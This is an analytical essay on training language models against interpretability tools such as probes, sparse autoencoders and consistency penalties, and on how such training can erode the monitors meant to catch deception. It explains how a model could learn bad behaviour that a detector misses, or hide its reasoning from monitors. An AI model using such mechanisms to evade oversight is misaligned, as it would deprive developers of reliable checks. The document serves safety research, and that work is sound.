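Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about the danger of straightforward uses in language models, but argues that the danger depends on which part of the system the training signal changes.

Byrnes's example is human compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so something in the brain must respond to the content of their beliefs. Byrnes thinks this works because the brain updates beliefs and desires separately. Suppose an AI system had the same division and expected one of its plans to mislead a customer. A tool could read that belief and lower the plan's reward, which would make the system want the plan less. The belief would change only if it made bad predictions, so the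 reward would not push it to become harder to read.

Byrnes later added the correction that the reward can still make the system repeat a harmful plan if it happens to come up with one that the tool misses. The separation stops training from directly reshaping beliefs to escape the tool, but training can still select among plans that already exist. He also admits that human compassion often fails, and presents the idea as worth studying rather than as a solution.

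In a language model, the same weights hold what the model has learned about the world and what it tends to do. Commenters suggested separating the two with gradient routing, which restricts some training updates to chosen parameters. Nobody knows whether a capable model has separate parameters for "desires", or whether developers could create them without making it less capable.

The way a probe enters training makes a smaller difference of the same kind. If developers add a probe's score to the loss and compute gradients through it, each update directly changes the activations that the probe reads. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, the update is instead

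update = reward × gradient of log p(response)

where the reward might be the task score minus some multiple of the probe's score. The probe contributes only a number. The update makes flagged responses less likely, but no part of it directly pushes the model to write the same response with different activations. Taufeeque and colleagues proved this, according to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*.

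The protection is limited because responses and activations come from the same weights, so changing one usually changes the other. Training can similarly make a model's written reasoning less informative, even though no gradient passes through the monitor that reads it. One commenter on Nanda's post guessed that reinforcement learning would be worse, because what the model learned might carry over to more probes.

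The difference could still explain why updating the probes mattered so much in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, where gradients ran through them, but mattered little in Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments. In those experiments, honest solutions became more likely with a heavier penalty from the detector and a stronger pull towards the original model. That fits Nanda's argument, since both changes make dishonest solutions harder to reach.

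### Goodfire's "intentional design"

Goodfire, a start-up that builds interpretability tools, wants to go further and use them to control what a model learns from each example. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) calls this intentional design. The company has a lot of money at stake in the idea. It announced the plan along with a $150 million investment round that valued it at $1.25 billion, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with two Goodfire leaders.

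In Goodfire's main example, a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate speech would normally learn both the maths and the style. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to estimate how much the training update would strengthen each labelled feature, such as "pirate-style language", so that a developer can keep the maths and reject the style. Deleting the pirate directions from the update doesn't work, because training on the examples still reinforces pirate speech and the model learns it some other way. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that don't work against what the model learns from the data. It calls this "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients.

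Goodfire also used a probe to reward a model for avoiding made-up claims. The trained model writes a response, and a frozen copy of the original model processes the same text. The probe reads only the copy's activations, so the trained model can't change its score just by representing the text differently. The method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect made-up claims when applied to the trained model. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* reports a 58% reduction in made-up claims, but part of this came from also using probes to check the trained model's answers. The paper suggests that the training worked because an honest solution was easy to find, since the model could state what it knew and otherwise admit ignorance.

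Critics doubt that choosing parts of an update avoids Yudkowsky's objection. When Satya Benson asked about this in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026), one person replied that it would help only if developers could interpret every part correctly, because otherwise the training pressure would move to the parts they don't understand. For example, if labelled features account for 70% of an update, a developer could reject every pirate feature among them and the model could still learn some pirate speech from the other 30%. Another commenter said the plan was like a clever design for a perpetual motion machine, because it didn't address known results about Goodhart's law.

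The objection shows that the method offers no guarantee, but how much this matters depends on what the method is used for. A developer who uses it to keep a model from learning to talk like a pirate can tell from the model's outputs whether it worked. But if the unwanted behavior is deception, the interpretability tool may be the only way to notice that the model learned it anyway.

Goodfire proposes using different interpretability tools for training and testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, while tests before release can use slower, more powerful ones, such as activation oracles. Goodfire concedes that these tools may share assumptions about how networks represent information, which would limit their independence.

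That limit can be large. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of bad cases, and training removes everything that one of them catches. If their mistakes are unrelated, the other still catches 90% of what remains, but if they miss the same cases, it catches nothing. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* describes another way tools can be related, where training against one also makes the other less accurate. It recommends choosing what to train on and then making sure that unrelated measures remain for checking the result.

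### What each penalty leaves for checking

Most of this debate treats "training on internals" as a single practice. Penalties on structure, on differences between paired inputs and on a detector's score optimise different things, so they also compromise different tools:

| Penalty on | What training optimises | Tools that share the measure | More independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General structure (sparsity, modularity) | Fewer weights, active neurons or links between groups | Circuit size, modularity scores | Probes for bad behaviour, swap tests, predictions about new inputs |
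| Differences between paired inputs (BCT, ACT) | Closer outputs or activations | Similarity scores, anomaly detectors that use activation distance, mentions of the cue | Effects of new cues, swap tests |
| A detector of bad behaviour | A lower score from the detector | The detector, and others built from similar data | Behaviour in new situations, tools of a different type |

Yudkowsky's objection is weakest against penalties on structure. A limit on nonzero weights applies equally to good and bad behaviour, so it doesn't favour bad behaviour that is hard to detect. The main risk is that the network looks simpler than it is, as may have happened with softmax linear units. Small circuits are therefore poor evidence that such a penalty worked. Gao and colleagues used a check that the penalty hadn't rewarded. They predicted an error on long lists from a circuit, then found that error in the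 full model.

A penalty on paired inputs doesn't need a definition of bad behaviour either, but it can stop a detector from flagging inputs even if that detector was not used in training. Suppose an anomaly detector flags any input whose activations are more than 10 units from those of trusted inputs, and prompts with a misleading hint are 15 units away before ACT and 5 units away after it. The detector would stop flagging these prompts whether or not the hint still affected the answer, because ACT directly reduces the kind of distance that the detector measures. BCT has a similar effect on written reasoning, where it discourages the model from mentioning the hint.

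The choice of pairs also affects how closely consistency training resembles training against a detector. Matching two phrasings of an arithmetic question has little to do with misbehaviour. In Irpan and colleagues' jailbreak pairs, the model refused a plain request but answered a disguised one, so training on them targets bad behaviour. If developers used a deception probe to select the pairs, they would be training against that probe indirectly, even if its score never appeared in the loss.

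Yudkowsky's objection applies fully to a penalty on a detector's score, because the bad behaviour a model can most easily keep is whatever the detector misses. With probes, developers can at least hold some out of the penalty for testing, such as those trained on other data or at other layers. But held-out probes are only partly independent of the ones used in the penalty, so testing behaviour in new situations matters more for this penalty than for the others.

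### Why similarity can't judge a model trained for similarity

Suppose two developers train copies of the same model with ACT, using different data, and test them on 100 questions that include a misleading hint. Before training, the activations with and without the hint have an average cosine similarity of 0.80, and the hint changes 30 answers. After training, the similarity is 0.99 in both copies, but the hint changes 3 answers in one and 27 in the other. A developer who looked only at similarity would consider both a success. The high score shows that training made the activations similar, but finding out whether that helped requires a different measure, such as the number of answers the hint changes.

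Internal similarity might have been a reasonable guide before anyone trained models for it. In Sadrieh's experiments, better grouping by meaning no longer correlated with more stable answers once he trained for the grouping.

Judging methods by how similar they make a model's activations can also make a good method look bad. In Irpan and colleagues' experiments on Gemma-3-4B, ACT would easily have beaten BCT on activation distance, although the models trained with each method resisted sycophancy almost equally well.

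A check also becomes less independent each time developers use it to choose between models. If they train ten copies with different penalties and keep the one that does best on a swap test, they may have picked the copy with the least remaining influence, or the one whose influence that test is worst at detecting. They can reduce this problem by saving one kind of test for the model they intend to release. But if that model fails and they retrain until one passes, they have made the test part of training.
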